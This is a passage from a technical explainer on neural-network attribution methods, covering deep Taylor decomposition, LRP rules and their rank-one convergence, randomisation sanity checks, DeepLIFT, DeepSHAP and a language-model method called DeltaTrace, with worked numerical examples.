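Montavon and colleagues choose a direction based on the values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any real number, they take the nearest root. ReLU activations cannot be negative, but the nearest root might contain negative values, so they use the $z^+$ direction for these. For pixels with a minimum and a maximum value, they move those with positive weights towards the minimum and those with negative weights towards the maximum.

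*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* states that the $z^+$ derivation requires positive inputs and a negative bias. Moving all the inputs with positive weights to zero then leaves only negative contributions and the bias, so the sum must reach zero along the way. Ordinary training produces biases of both signs, and a positive bias removes this guarantee. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)$ still outputs 1 at $x_1=0$, and its root is at $x_1=-1$, which no ReLU activation can reach.

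The derivation also covers a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its hidden units. Hidden units can't be negative, so the output is zero only when every hidden unit is zero. Expanding around that point assigns each hidden unit a relevance equal to its activation, which the formula for one unit then redistributes to the inputs. Montavon and colleagues trained such a network, with 400 hidden units and no positive biases, to output 100 if a picture of two handwritten digits contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The maps from deep Taylor decomposition had no negative values, and the values in each map added up to the output. Expanding the whole network around a nearby root lost much of the relevance.

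### What has to hold in a deep network

In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden unit depends on all the layers above it, and the next step down must expand that relevance as a function of the activations below. The rules for one unit carry over if the root points stay where this function is linear and each unit's relevance is its activation times a constant. The analyst also needs a reason to choose these root points over others. A long chain of such steps must still reflect what the upper layers computed, or the map will not explain the prediction.

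### Root points outside the linear region

One motive for expanding layer by layer was that a deep network's linear regions are tiny, which leaves little space for a root point. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the recursion does not create more space. At the output, the relevance is the explained score, so the two have the same linear region. One layer down, the relevance is built from slopes of the relevance above, so a root point must stay inside the linear region above as well as the one in its own layer. Each step can therefore shrink the set of admissible root points but not enlarge it.

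The theory requires the network's gradient at every root point to match its gradient at the input, but the propagation rules don't check this. They find a root point from one unit's weights and bias, without using the rest of the network. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten units, using random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradients. For the gamma rule with $\gamma=1$, the gradients agreed at 38.7% of the root points. The other rules they tried also gave agreement at fewer than 100% of the root points.

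At 13.85% of the gamma rule's root points, the network's output was the same as at the original input. Comparing the input with such a point cannot explain the output. In the example network, the $z^+$ root of $h_2$ is also such a point. It is $(1,1)$, where $y$ is still 4 because $h_1$ falls from 3 to 2 while $h_2$ falls from 2 to 0.

The network in this test was small and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf reply that one failure refutes a general guarantee, and that deeper networks have more regions. But the 38.7% figure only roughly measures the share of valid expansions. Two points can have equal gradients and still lie in different regions, which would make the true share lower. A single unit's expansion can also be valid when the gradients differ. The shortest-route root of $h_2$, at $(1.2,\,1.4)$, lies where $h_3$ is on, so the example network has a different gradient there. The expansion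 of $h_2$ is still exact, because in a network with one hidden layer $h_3$ does not affect $h_2$.

Montavon and colleagues ruled out positive biases so that the origin would always be a root point. Sixt and Landgraf answer that the output may be zero there only because the units are inactive. At the origin, $h_2$ has a slope of zero, so an expansion there assigns no relevance to either feature. Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer's expansion would then have to differentiate the expansion of the layer above. A network with $n$ layers would therefore involve derivatives of order $n$, and it is unclear how these behave.

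### Relevance as a constant times the activation

Expanding the true relevance function at every layer would be slow, so Montavon and colleagues replace it with a relevance model, a simpler function that predicts a unit's relevance from the activations below. The version behind the usual rules needs no training. It assumes that $R_k=c_ka_k$, with a positive constant $c_k$. Then

$$R_k=c_k\max(0,\,w\cdot a+b)=\max(0,\;c_kw\cdot a+c_kb),$$

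which is another ReLU unit with rescaled weights and bias. Its root points are the same as before, and $c_k$ cancels when the formula divides the relevance. The rules for one unit then apply at any depth.

The assumption cannot hold for all inputs because, as Sixt and Landgraf point out, a different input can produce a completely different output, and so a different amount of relevance. They accept that $c_k$ might be constant within one linear region. It is constant there for LRP-0, because $c_k$ is then the derivative of the output with respect to the unit, although that derivative can be negative.

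For the $z^+$ rule, $c_k$ can vary even within a region. At $(2,1)$ the rule sends the whole output of the example network to $h_1$, so the relevance of $h_1$ is $2h_1-h_2$ and its factor is

$$c_1=2-\frac{h_2}{h_1}.$$

Theّ value of $c_1$ is $\tfrac43$ at $(2,1)$ and $\tfrac45$ at $(4,1)$, although the network computes $3x_2+1$ at both points. As a function of the inputs, the relevance of $h_1$ is also $3x_2+1$, so a Taylor expansion of it would give $x_1$ nothing. Wrongly treating $c_1$ as a constant gives $x_1$ a share of $\tfrac83$ at $(2,1)$, twice that of $x_2$.

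### The choice of root point

Deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness theorem like those for the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. Montavon and colleagues require relevance to be conserved and never negative, but they note that many different explanations satisfy both requirements. For example, spreading the output evenly over all pixels satisfies both, and so does assigning all of it to the first pixel. Their algorithm selects among these explanations through its choice of root points.

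The permitted range of the inputs narrows the choice of root, but usually leaves many admissible roots. Sixt and Landgraf report that the same group later recommended mixing rules and asking people which kind of explanation they understand best, which may be sensible practice but does not derive the rules.

Sixt and Landgraf then work out what the recursion gives in general. When the method expands a unit, the relevance of its input $a_j$ is a slope times $a_j-\tilde a_j$. The next layer down needs the derivative of that relevance. If the root point stays fixed when the activations change slightly, the derivative is just the slope. The slopes of successive layers then multiply as in the chain rule, and the attributions are

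$$\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x).$$

With a root point at zero, this is gradient times input. So if the root points are locally constant, the recursion leads back to the unstable gradient it was meant to improve on.

If the root point moves with the activations, its own derivative enters the calculation, and the theory puts no limit on it. A small network shows how much this matters. Let the first layer copy two positive inputs, $a_1=x_1$ and $a_2=x_2$, and let the output be $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$. At $(2,1)$ the output is 2. Here are two ways of choosing a root point for it:

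| | Fixed root | Moving root |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for $\tilde a$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$ | $(a_1-\tfrac32a_2,\ 1-a_1+\tfrac32a_2)$ |
| Value at this input | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$ |
| Relevance of $a_1$ | $a_1-\tfrac12=\tfrac32$ | $\tfrac32a_2=\tfrac32$ |
| Relevance of $a_2$ | $a_2-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ | $a_1-\tfrac12a_2-1=\tfrac12$ |

Both formulas give the same root point at this input, and the output is zero there. The hidden units therefore receive the same relevance. But with the fixed root, the relevance of $a_1$ depends only on $x_1$, so the next expansion sends $\tfrac32$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac12$ to $x_2$. With the moving root, the relevance of $a_1$ depends only on $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives $\tfrac32$. The relevance of $a_2$ can go to $x_1$ if we choose the root $(\tfrac32,1)$. This changes the attributions from $(\tfrac32,\tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac32)$.

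Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. The output of a particular rule is still not arbitrary, because the $z^+$ rule, for example, always produces the same explanation for the same network and input. But an analyst cannot defend that explanation by saying that it follows from a Taylor expansion, since the opposite explanation may also follow from one.

### Testing maps by randomising parameters

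A rule with a weak derivation might still work. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that any explanation ought to pass. The tester replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compares each new map with the original. Randomising the last layer is enough to scramble the predictions, so the map should change too. The maps of Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed.

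Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the $z^+$ rule fails in the same way, and traced the failure to the rule's matrices of fractions, which have no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two units and the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the upper layers give all the relevance to the first unit, the layer below receives $(0.7,\,0.3)$. If they give it all to the second unit, the layer below receives $(0.4,\,0.6)$. These results differ by 0.3 in each entry, and every further layer multiplies the difference by 0.3 again. After five layers the difference is $0.3^5=0.00243$, so the two maps are almost the same, about $(0.5725,\,0.4275)$ and $(0.5700,\,0.4300)$, even though the upper layers gave all the relevance to different units.

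Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that if the matrices are non-negative and approach a limit, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The relevance from the upper layers can then change only the size or the sign of the map. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so the size is lost too.

The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with weighted sums of the old ones. Since no weight is negative, these sums lie between the old columns, so the largest angle can't grow. The theorem excludes limits with a column of zeros or two columns at right angles, because otherwise the angle might not shrink to zero. For example, the identity matrix has columns at right angles, and multiplying by it leaves the product's columns unchanged.

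Fully connected layers generally meet these conditions. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between neighbouring positions, so they converge more slowly, and a convolution that covers a single position does not mix relevance between positions at all. The theorem describes an infinite product, so it does not give the speed of convergence in a network with 16 layers. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns became identical up to rounding after seven multiplications.

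Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors and passing each one down. They then recorded the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. They used 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier with connections that skip layers. For nearly every modified form of backpropagation they tested, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were LRP-0, DeepLIFT (which passes back differences between two runs), and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, which converged less on VGG-16. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999.

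On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an index of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. As expected, the converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The converging methods also produced similar maps after the upper layers were randomised, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a $z^+$ map, as rank-one convergence allows, so they also compared the reversed map.

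Negative entries can prevent convergence, but they bring back the problem of shares that are many times larger than the relevance they divide. With the columns $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,\,1.5)$, which also add up to 1, each layer doubles the difference. After five layers the columns are $(16.5,\,-15.5)$ and $(-15.5,\,16.5)$, and the decision at the top is still visible. In the experiments, the setting $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ likewise gave noisier maps.

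Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because it is easy to blame the network for a strange map, and because most pictures in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. If a photograph contains just a cat, a map of whatever stands out in it will look like a good explanation of "cat".

### A map that finds the right object

A 2022 result from Arras, Osman and Samek seemed to contradict this account. They reported that the $z^+$ rule did very well on a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, with relevance falling mostly on the objects the question was about. They suggested that convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

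Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. When they computed the map for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", it looked the same. When they changed the question, the map highlighted other objects. The question affects the map because the network joins the encoded question to the image features before its final layers. Training aligns the two, so relevant positions produce stronger activations in the forward pass, and the rule uses those activations. The map can therefore show which object the question refers to, but not why the network gave one answer rather than another.

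### Composite rules as a remedy

Composite strategies reduce the problem because they use LRP-0 and the epsilon rule near the output, where the negative entries in these rules' matrices keep the classes distinct. Kohlbrenner and colleagues separated the cat from the dog in their test photograph with a composite.

The remedy works only in those upper layers. In VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found no convergence in the fully connected layers, but convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule applied. The upper layers can strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but cannot change which details stand out within an area. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to adjusting a fixed picture on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the grid has 64 cells.

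That is enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it. It does not help if two classes depend on different details of the same small area, such as the colour and the texture of one patch of fur. ResNet-50 gains even less, because it averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, so every position receives the same signal on the way back. Its last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few convolutions mix them all. The composite still converged in ResNet-50.

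Contrastive LRP instead subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the two-unit example, this would leave a difference of 0.00243, which becomes visible once the software rescales it. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not change the underlying convergence. The subtraction recovers whatever trace of the decision remains, and that trace shrinks with every layer.

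### Faults in the randomisation check

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, question whether the randomisation check separates good maps from bad ones. They covered the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP were clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at finding patches that mattered. But Guided Backpropagation does much worse than those three methods on the randomisation check.

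Part of the conflict comes from the similarity index. It multiplies two factors, one that compares the means of two maps $A$ and $B$ and one that compares their patterns. The second factor is

$$\frac{C+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, which makes this factor very small. A method that returned random numbers would therefore pass the check with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods gain an advantage that has nothing to do with how well they explain the network.

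Randomisation also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, no upper layer can, whether trained or random, so a good map should assign that feature no relevance in both cases. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that LRP still marked the outline of a fish but not the surface of a lake. A map of the activations at the twelfth layer already showed much of this pattern.

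Large activations also tend to stay important when weights are randomised. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, every activation in one is at least ten times as large as every activation in the other, and both groups have random weights with a mean of zero. If the large group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the small group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Connections that skip layers preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, most of the signal bypassed that layer. The class scores before and after were therefore strongly correlated, and a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

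Binder and colleagues accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether the parameters affect a map at all, but reject it as a way to rank methods. Their objection seems right, and it weakens any argument that rests on similarity scores alone. But it does not justify the $z^+$ rule, whose maps for two different classes are nearly identical even when nothing in the trained network is randomised. The upper layers that distinguish the classes have almost no effect on these maps. Shared lower layers explain some resemblance, but not this much.

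### Maps as pictures of the information used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend the maps by reinterpreting them. In their account, a map from the $z^+$ rule or Guided Backpropagation reproduces the part of the input that the network used, rather than scoring the pixels.

Their argument is geometric. A ReLU unit without a bias is active when its weight vector is less than 90 degrees from the input. The gradient is a sum of the active units' weight vectors, some with positive and some with negative coefficients. Guided Backpropagation removes the terms with negative coefficients, and the $z^+$ rule has a similar effect because it filters out negative weights. The remaining vectors all lean towards the input. If there are many of them and their directions are evenly spread, their components perpendicular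 to the input cancel and the sum points along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer with enough random units of this kind, the map is approximately the input image. They also prove that, if the weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, a map aligned with one layer's activations leads to better alignment with the input below.

This would explain why randomising the parameters changes the maps so little, since random weights reproduce the input at least as well as trained ones. In VGG-16 the alignment was stronger with random weights. The maps from the trained network kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches around it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the missing background to the upper layers, where it does not activate the units.

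They present two experiments against the rival explanations. In the first, they removed most of the upper weights instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, and they take this as evidence against rank-one convergence. But removing that many weights can produce columns of zeros and columns at right angles, which the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes. In the second experiment, they passed back only the largest tenth or only the smallest tenth of a layer's active units. From the upper layers, both gave the same map. This counts against large activations as the main cause, but under the $z^+$ rule, rank-one convergence would give the same result, because the starting point no longer matters. The new account has an advantage for Guided Backpropagation, whose backward pass is not a product of non-negative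 matrices.

If the maps show the information that the network used, feeding them back into the network should often lead to the same decision. Zheng and colleagues tried this with Guided Backpropagation and an 18-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The network made fewer mistakes when the map was enough to reproduce its decision than when it was not, so the maps contain some useful information about how reliable a prediction is.

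On this reading, however, a pixel's value in the map is no longer its share of the output. Zheng and colleagues leave out the scaling factor that conserves relevance because rescaling the map for display cancels it. They keep the $z^+$ rule to draw a picture of the input, but give up the decomposition that Montavon and colleagues derived using Taylor expansions.

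## Passing back the difference between two runs

LRP divides up the output of a single run. Another group of methods runs the network twice, once on the input and once on a baseline, and divides up the difference between the outputs. The backward pass follows the chain rule, but uses ratios of finite changes instead of derivatives.

### The chain rule for finite changes

Let $\Delta$ stand for a quantity's value in the input run minus its value in the baseline run. A ReLU unit with sum $s$ and activation $h$ has the ratio $\Delta h/\Delta s$, which is the average slope of ReLU between the two sums. Weighted sums need no new rule, because the bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so $\Delta s=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$ holds for changes of any size.

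For the example network with input $(2,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the two runs give:

| Unit | Sum, baseline to input | Activation, baseline to input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2/3 |
| $h_3$ | 0 to −1 | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The backward pass starts with the output weights $(2,-1,3)$. Multiplying them by the ratios gives $(2,-\tfrac23,0)$, and multiplying that row by $W_1$ gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac83)$. The features changed by 2 and 1, so their shares are $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$, which add up to the output difference of 4.

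The shares add up in any network whose operations all have suitable coefficients. Suppose that for each operation $v=f(u_1,\dots,u_k)$ there are numbers $D_j$ such that

$$\Delta v=\sum_j D_j\,\Delta u_j .$$

Give the output the multiplier $m_y=1$ and work backward, keeping a list of values and their multipliers. At the start the list contains only $y$, so the total $\sum_u m_u\,\Delta u$ equals $\Delta y$. Each step removes the result $v$ of the latest remaining operation and adds $m_vD_j$ to the multiplier of each $u_j$. The total does not change, because

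$$m_v\,\Delta v=\sum_j (m_vD_j)\,\Delta u_j .$$

By induction over the operations, the total is still $\Delta y$ when only the input features remain, so $\sum_i m_i\,\Delta x_i=\Delta y$. If a ReLU's sum is the same in both runs, its ratio is $0/0$. Any number then satisfies the condition, so software can use the derivative.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced this calculation as DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They call the use of $\Delta h/\Delta s$ at each nonlinear unit the Rescale rule.

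One reason for using finite changes is to avoid the jumps in gradient-based attributions. For a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ with $x$ just above 10, gradient times input assigns about 10 to $x$ and about $-10$ to the bias, although the output is barely above zero. With a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule assigns $x$ exactly the output, which grows continuously from zero as $x$ passes 10.

Biases also make the rule differ from LRP-0. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two agree for a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero. In the example, LRP-0 uses a ratio of 1 for $h_2$ instead of $\tfrac23$, because it measures the unit's sum from zero rather than from its baseline value of $-1$.

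### When the shares match Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients gives the same shares, $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$, and the two methods agree for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average slope along the line is $\Delta h/\Delta s$. The network's gradient is a weighted sum of these slopes, so its average is the same weighted sum of their averages.

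With a second hidden layer the argument fails. Take

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1),\qquad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1),$$

with input $(2,2)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 2. On the straight line, $a_1$ and the output unit both switch on exactly halfway. The slope of $y$ with respect to each feature is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so Integrated Gradients gives $(1,1)$. The Rescale rule uses a ratio of $\tfrac12$ for $a_1$ and $\tfrac23$ for the output unit, which gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac43)$.

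The ratio of $\tfrac23$ would be the output unit's average slope if its sum rose steadily from $-1$ to 2, but the sum rises faster once $a_1$ switches on, and the unit is on for only half of the line. Correcting the ratio to $\tfrac12$ would not be enough, because the two units are on at the same time, so the average of the product of their slopes is $\tfrac12$, while the product of their average slopes is $\tfrac14$.

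Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients as the change in the input shrinks. One can therefore split the line into short steps and add up the shares. Two steps are enough in this example. The step from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ contributes nothing, and the step from $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ contributes $(1,1)$.

Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar results on most of the image and text classifiers they tested. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies activations together. They explain the failure with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at a baseline of zero to 1 at $(2,1)$. A program that applies the Rescale rule to the ReLUs but uses ordinary derivatives for the product gives each feature a share of 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1. The ordinary derivatives of a product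 do not satisfy the condition on $D_j$, so products need a separate rule.

### Separating positive and negative contributions

DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit's sum into two groups. It then computes each group's Shapley value by averaging the group's effect over the two orders in which the groups could be added.

For $h_2$ in the example, $x_1$ raises the sum by 4 and $x_2$ lowers it by 1, starting from $-1$. If the rise comes first, the activation goes from 0 to 3 and then to 2. If the fall comes first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 2. The average changes are 2.5 for $x_1$ and $-0.5$ for $x_2$, whereas the Rescale rule gives $\tfrac83$ and $-\tfrac23$. Over the whole network, RevealCancel gives $(0,4)$, the same as the Shapley value. They match here because each unit that receives contributions of both signs receives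 only one positive and one negative contribution. With many features, RevealCancel still divides the positive and negative shares among the features in proportion to their contributions, so it only approximates the Shapley value.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. One task was to detect whether a sequence contained two motifs, short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed the relevance of one motif when both were present. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. In the convolutional layers, Shrikumar and colleagues preferred the Rescale rule because RevealCancel can assign shares through units that are off in both runs, as it does through $h_3$ in the example. This adds noise to the shares if those units have responded only to noise.

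### Why DeepLIFT maps depend on the upper layers

Unlike the $z^+$ rule, DeepLIFT does not converge to rank one, and Sixt and colleagues trace this to how it combines positive and negative contributions. The $z^+$ rule's matrices have no negative entries, but DeepLIFT keeps the signs of the weights. A negative multiplier that passes back through a negative weight becomes positive and combines with the positive multipliers from other units.

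To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing by passing positive relevance back only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. This leaves two separate chains. The product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries, so both chains should converge. The altered method did converge, and was among the fastest.

In the example network, the $z^+$ rule gave attributions in a ratio of two to one for both outputs, $y$ and $y'=2h_1$. The Rescale rule gives $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$ for $y$ and $(4,2)$ for $y'$, so the ranking of the features depends on the output.

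### Passing Shapley values through several models

DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's original 2017 version used the average input as its baseline. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) instead computes the shares relative to each of many baselines, then averages the shares. The results can differ when the function is nonlinear. For $f(x)=|x|$ at $x=1$, the baselines $-1$ and $1$ each give an output difference of 0, so the average difference is also 0. Averaging the baselines first gives a baseline of 0 and an output difference of 1.

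*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends the method to chains that mix neural networks, decision trees and linear models. Any method with complete attributions can explain a single stage. The calculation divides each intermediate value's share by the change in that value, then multiplies the result by the stage's own attributions. The induction over operations also works for whole stages.

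This lets companies explain a joint prediction without showing each other their models. In a simulated example, a bank's model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other firms. The bank works out how much each score contributed and sends that number to the firm that produced the score, which divides it among its own input features. All three must use the same baselines. The combined explanation showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of an applicant's oldest account, which an explanation of the bank's model alone would not have shown.

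The method becomes approximate when it passes a share from a unit to the features that feed into it. A ReLU has one input, its sum, so assigning the whole change $\Delta h$ to that sum is exact. The Rescale rule then divides $\Delta h$ among the features in proportion to their effects on the sum, as if the unit were linear. This ignores interactions between features inside the unit, which is why the rule's results differ from the Shapley values in the example network. Chen and colleagues prove that the method is exact if every stage is linear.

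Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe the method as accepting bias in exchange for speed in the published version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022). When they used it to explain the prediction errors of a mortality model, it was about 100 times as fast as methods that run the model on many altered inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) mentions a less biased alternative, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which passes probability distributions through the network but needs many more runs.

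Chen and colleagues recommend their method for debugging and for finding scientific leads, but advise more caution when the stakes are high. One reason for caution is that the method does not guarantee implementation invariance, so rewriting the same function as a different chain can change the shares.

### DeltaTrace: explaining a whole response

*DeltaTrace*, from October 2026, applies the finite chain rule to language models. It explains how a chosen set of prompt tokens affected a response that the model has already written. The score is the log-probability of the response, or of a span $T$ within it:

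$$F=\sum_{t\in T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

One run uses the original prompt $x$, and the other uses the reference prompt, which replaces every token under study with an end-of-sequence token. Both runs use the same stored response, so the change $\Delta F$ comes entirely from the prompt. Each token's share of $\Delta F$ is the dot product of the change in its embedding and the multipliers from the backward pass. The shares add up to $\Delta F$. A token with a negative share made the response less likely.

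Attention requires a rule for products, because the attention weights $P$ and the values $V$ both change between the runs. *DeltaTrace* uses the midpoints $\bar P$ and $\bar V$ of the two runs:

$$\Delta(PV)=\bar P\,\Delta V+\Delta P\,\bar V .$$

Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 5. Their product rises from 0.2 to 3, a change of 2.8. The value's share is the average weight times the change in the value, $0.4\times4=1.6$. The weight's share is the change in the weight times the average value, $0.4\times3=1.2$. Ordinary derivatives at the original input, where the weight is 0.6 and the value is 5, would give $0.6\times4+0.4\times5=4.4$, which counts the joint effect of the two changes twice.

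Other splits also add up to 2.8. If the weight changes first, the value's share is 2.4 and the weight's is 0.4. If the value changes first, the value's share is 0.8 and the weight's is 2. The midpoint rule averages the shares from the two orders, as the Shapley value does. Because the weight gets a share, a token can also receive credit for directing attention, which it can't when the attention weights are frozen.

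The share of the weights then passes through the softmax to the attention scores $z_i$. In each run, $\log p_i=z_i-a$, where $a$ is the same for every token. Dividing the change in each probability by the change in its logarithm gives a factor $\ell_i$, so

$$\Delta p_i=\ell_i\,(\Delta z_i-\Delta a),\qquad \ell_i=\frac{\Delta p_i}{\Delta\log p_i}.$$

The probabilities add up to 1 in both runs, so their changes add up to 0. Therefore $\Delta a$ is the average of the $\Delta z_i$, weighted by $\ell_i$. This gives an exact formula for $\Delta p_i$ in terms of the changes in the scores, as the induction requires. The midpoint rule for products gives exact rules for gated activations and normalisation.

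The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many tokens it explains. It processes attention in small blocks, so the extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic still grows with the square of that length. For 16 examples on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the calculation took 11.4 seconds in total and used up to 18.8 GB of memory. FlashTrace, another method, which traces importance back from a whole span of the response, took 12.2 seconds and used 21.5 GB.

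### Results on Qwen3-8B

*DeltaTrace* compares seven methods on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. One of them is AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. The main test masks the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and measures how quickly the log-probability of the response falls. A lower score means an earlier fall. Some of the scores were:

| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
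| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Combining several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Looking up two keys | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Looking up four keys | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Looking up eight keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

*DeltaTrace* had the best score on 10 tasks but did worse than FlashTrace on the three that involve looking up several keys among distractors. With eight keys, it also did worse than AttnLRP. On a variant of the test that also checks whether the size of the shares matches the fall in the score, *DeltaTrace* was best on 11 tasks, but not on those with four and eight keys. The test may favour *DeltaTrace* because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that *DeltaTrace* uses for its reference. Deletion scores also have more general limits.

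A separate test measured how much of the evidence marked as relevant appeared among the highest-ranked tokens. *DeltaTrace* found the most evidence on all ten tasks that involved retrieving items or following chains of variable assignments. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts for 42 of the 48 questions (87.5%) and *DeltaTrace* for 41 (85.4%).

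When the task was to look up eight keys, *DeltaTrace* found 13.6% of the marked evidence and FlashTrace 7.7%, but masking the tokens that FlashTrace ranked highest lowered the score sooner. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with layers that keep a running memory, *DeltaTrace* again found more of the evidence in all three lookup tasks but had worse deletion scores. *DeltaTrace* divides the effect of masking all the tokens together into shares, so the shares need not predict the effect of masking only some of the tokens.

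## One function, many chains of layers

DeepLIFT and many LRP rules can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function in different steps. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect and require implementation invariance, which means that such networks must receive the same attributions. Defenders of propagation methods reply that an explanation should also describe the steps.

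### The argument for invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues take attribution to mean assigning the credit or blame for an output to the input features. This definition refers to inputs and outputs but not to the implementation, so two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because an informal definition can omit something the answer depends on. This one also omits the baseline, although Sundararajan and colleagues make every attribution depend on one. Credit can also depend on how a program computes its output. Suppose two programs return 1 if at least one of two alarms, A and B, is ringing. The first checks A, then checks B only if A is silent. The second checks B first, then checks A only if B is silent. If both alarms are ringing, it seems natural to credit A in the first program and B in the second,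 although the programs return the same output for every input.

A more practical argument is that a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent its function, so training from different random starting points may produce different parameter values that compute the same function. Any resulting difference in attributions would be due to the random starting point.

In the example network, the effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking of the inputs. Adding two identical units, $h_4=h_5=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with output weights of 10 and $-10$ leaves the function unchanged, because their contributions cancel for every input. But the $z^+$ rule excludes the negative contribution of $h_5$ and gives $h_4$ a large share of the relevance, so the attributions at $(2,1)$ change from $(\tfrac83,\tfrac43)$ to $(1,3)$. LRP-0 still gives $(0,3)$, because its messages through the two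 units cancel.

Separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, however. Two networks are exactly equivalent mainly when someone deliberately rewrites one to produce the other, for example to get a version that runs faster.

### Why derivatives comply and shares need not

A derivative is the same whichever steps the network uses, because the intermediate terms cancel in the chain rule. If $y$ depends on $u$ and $u$ depends on $x$, then

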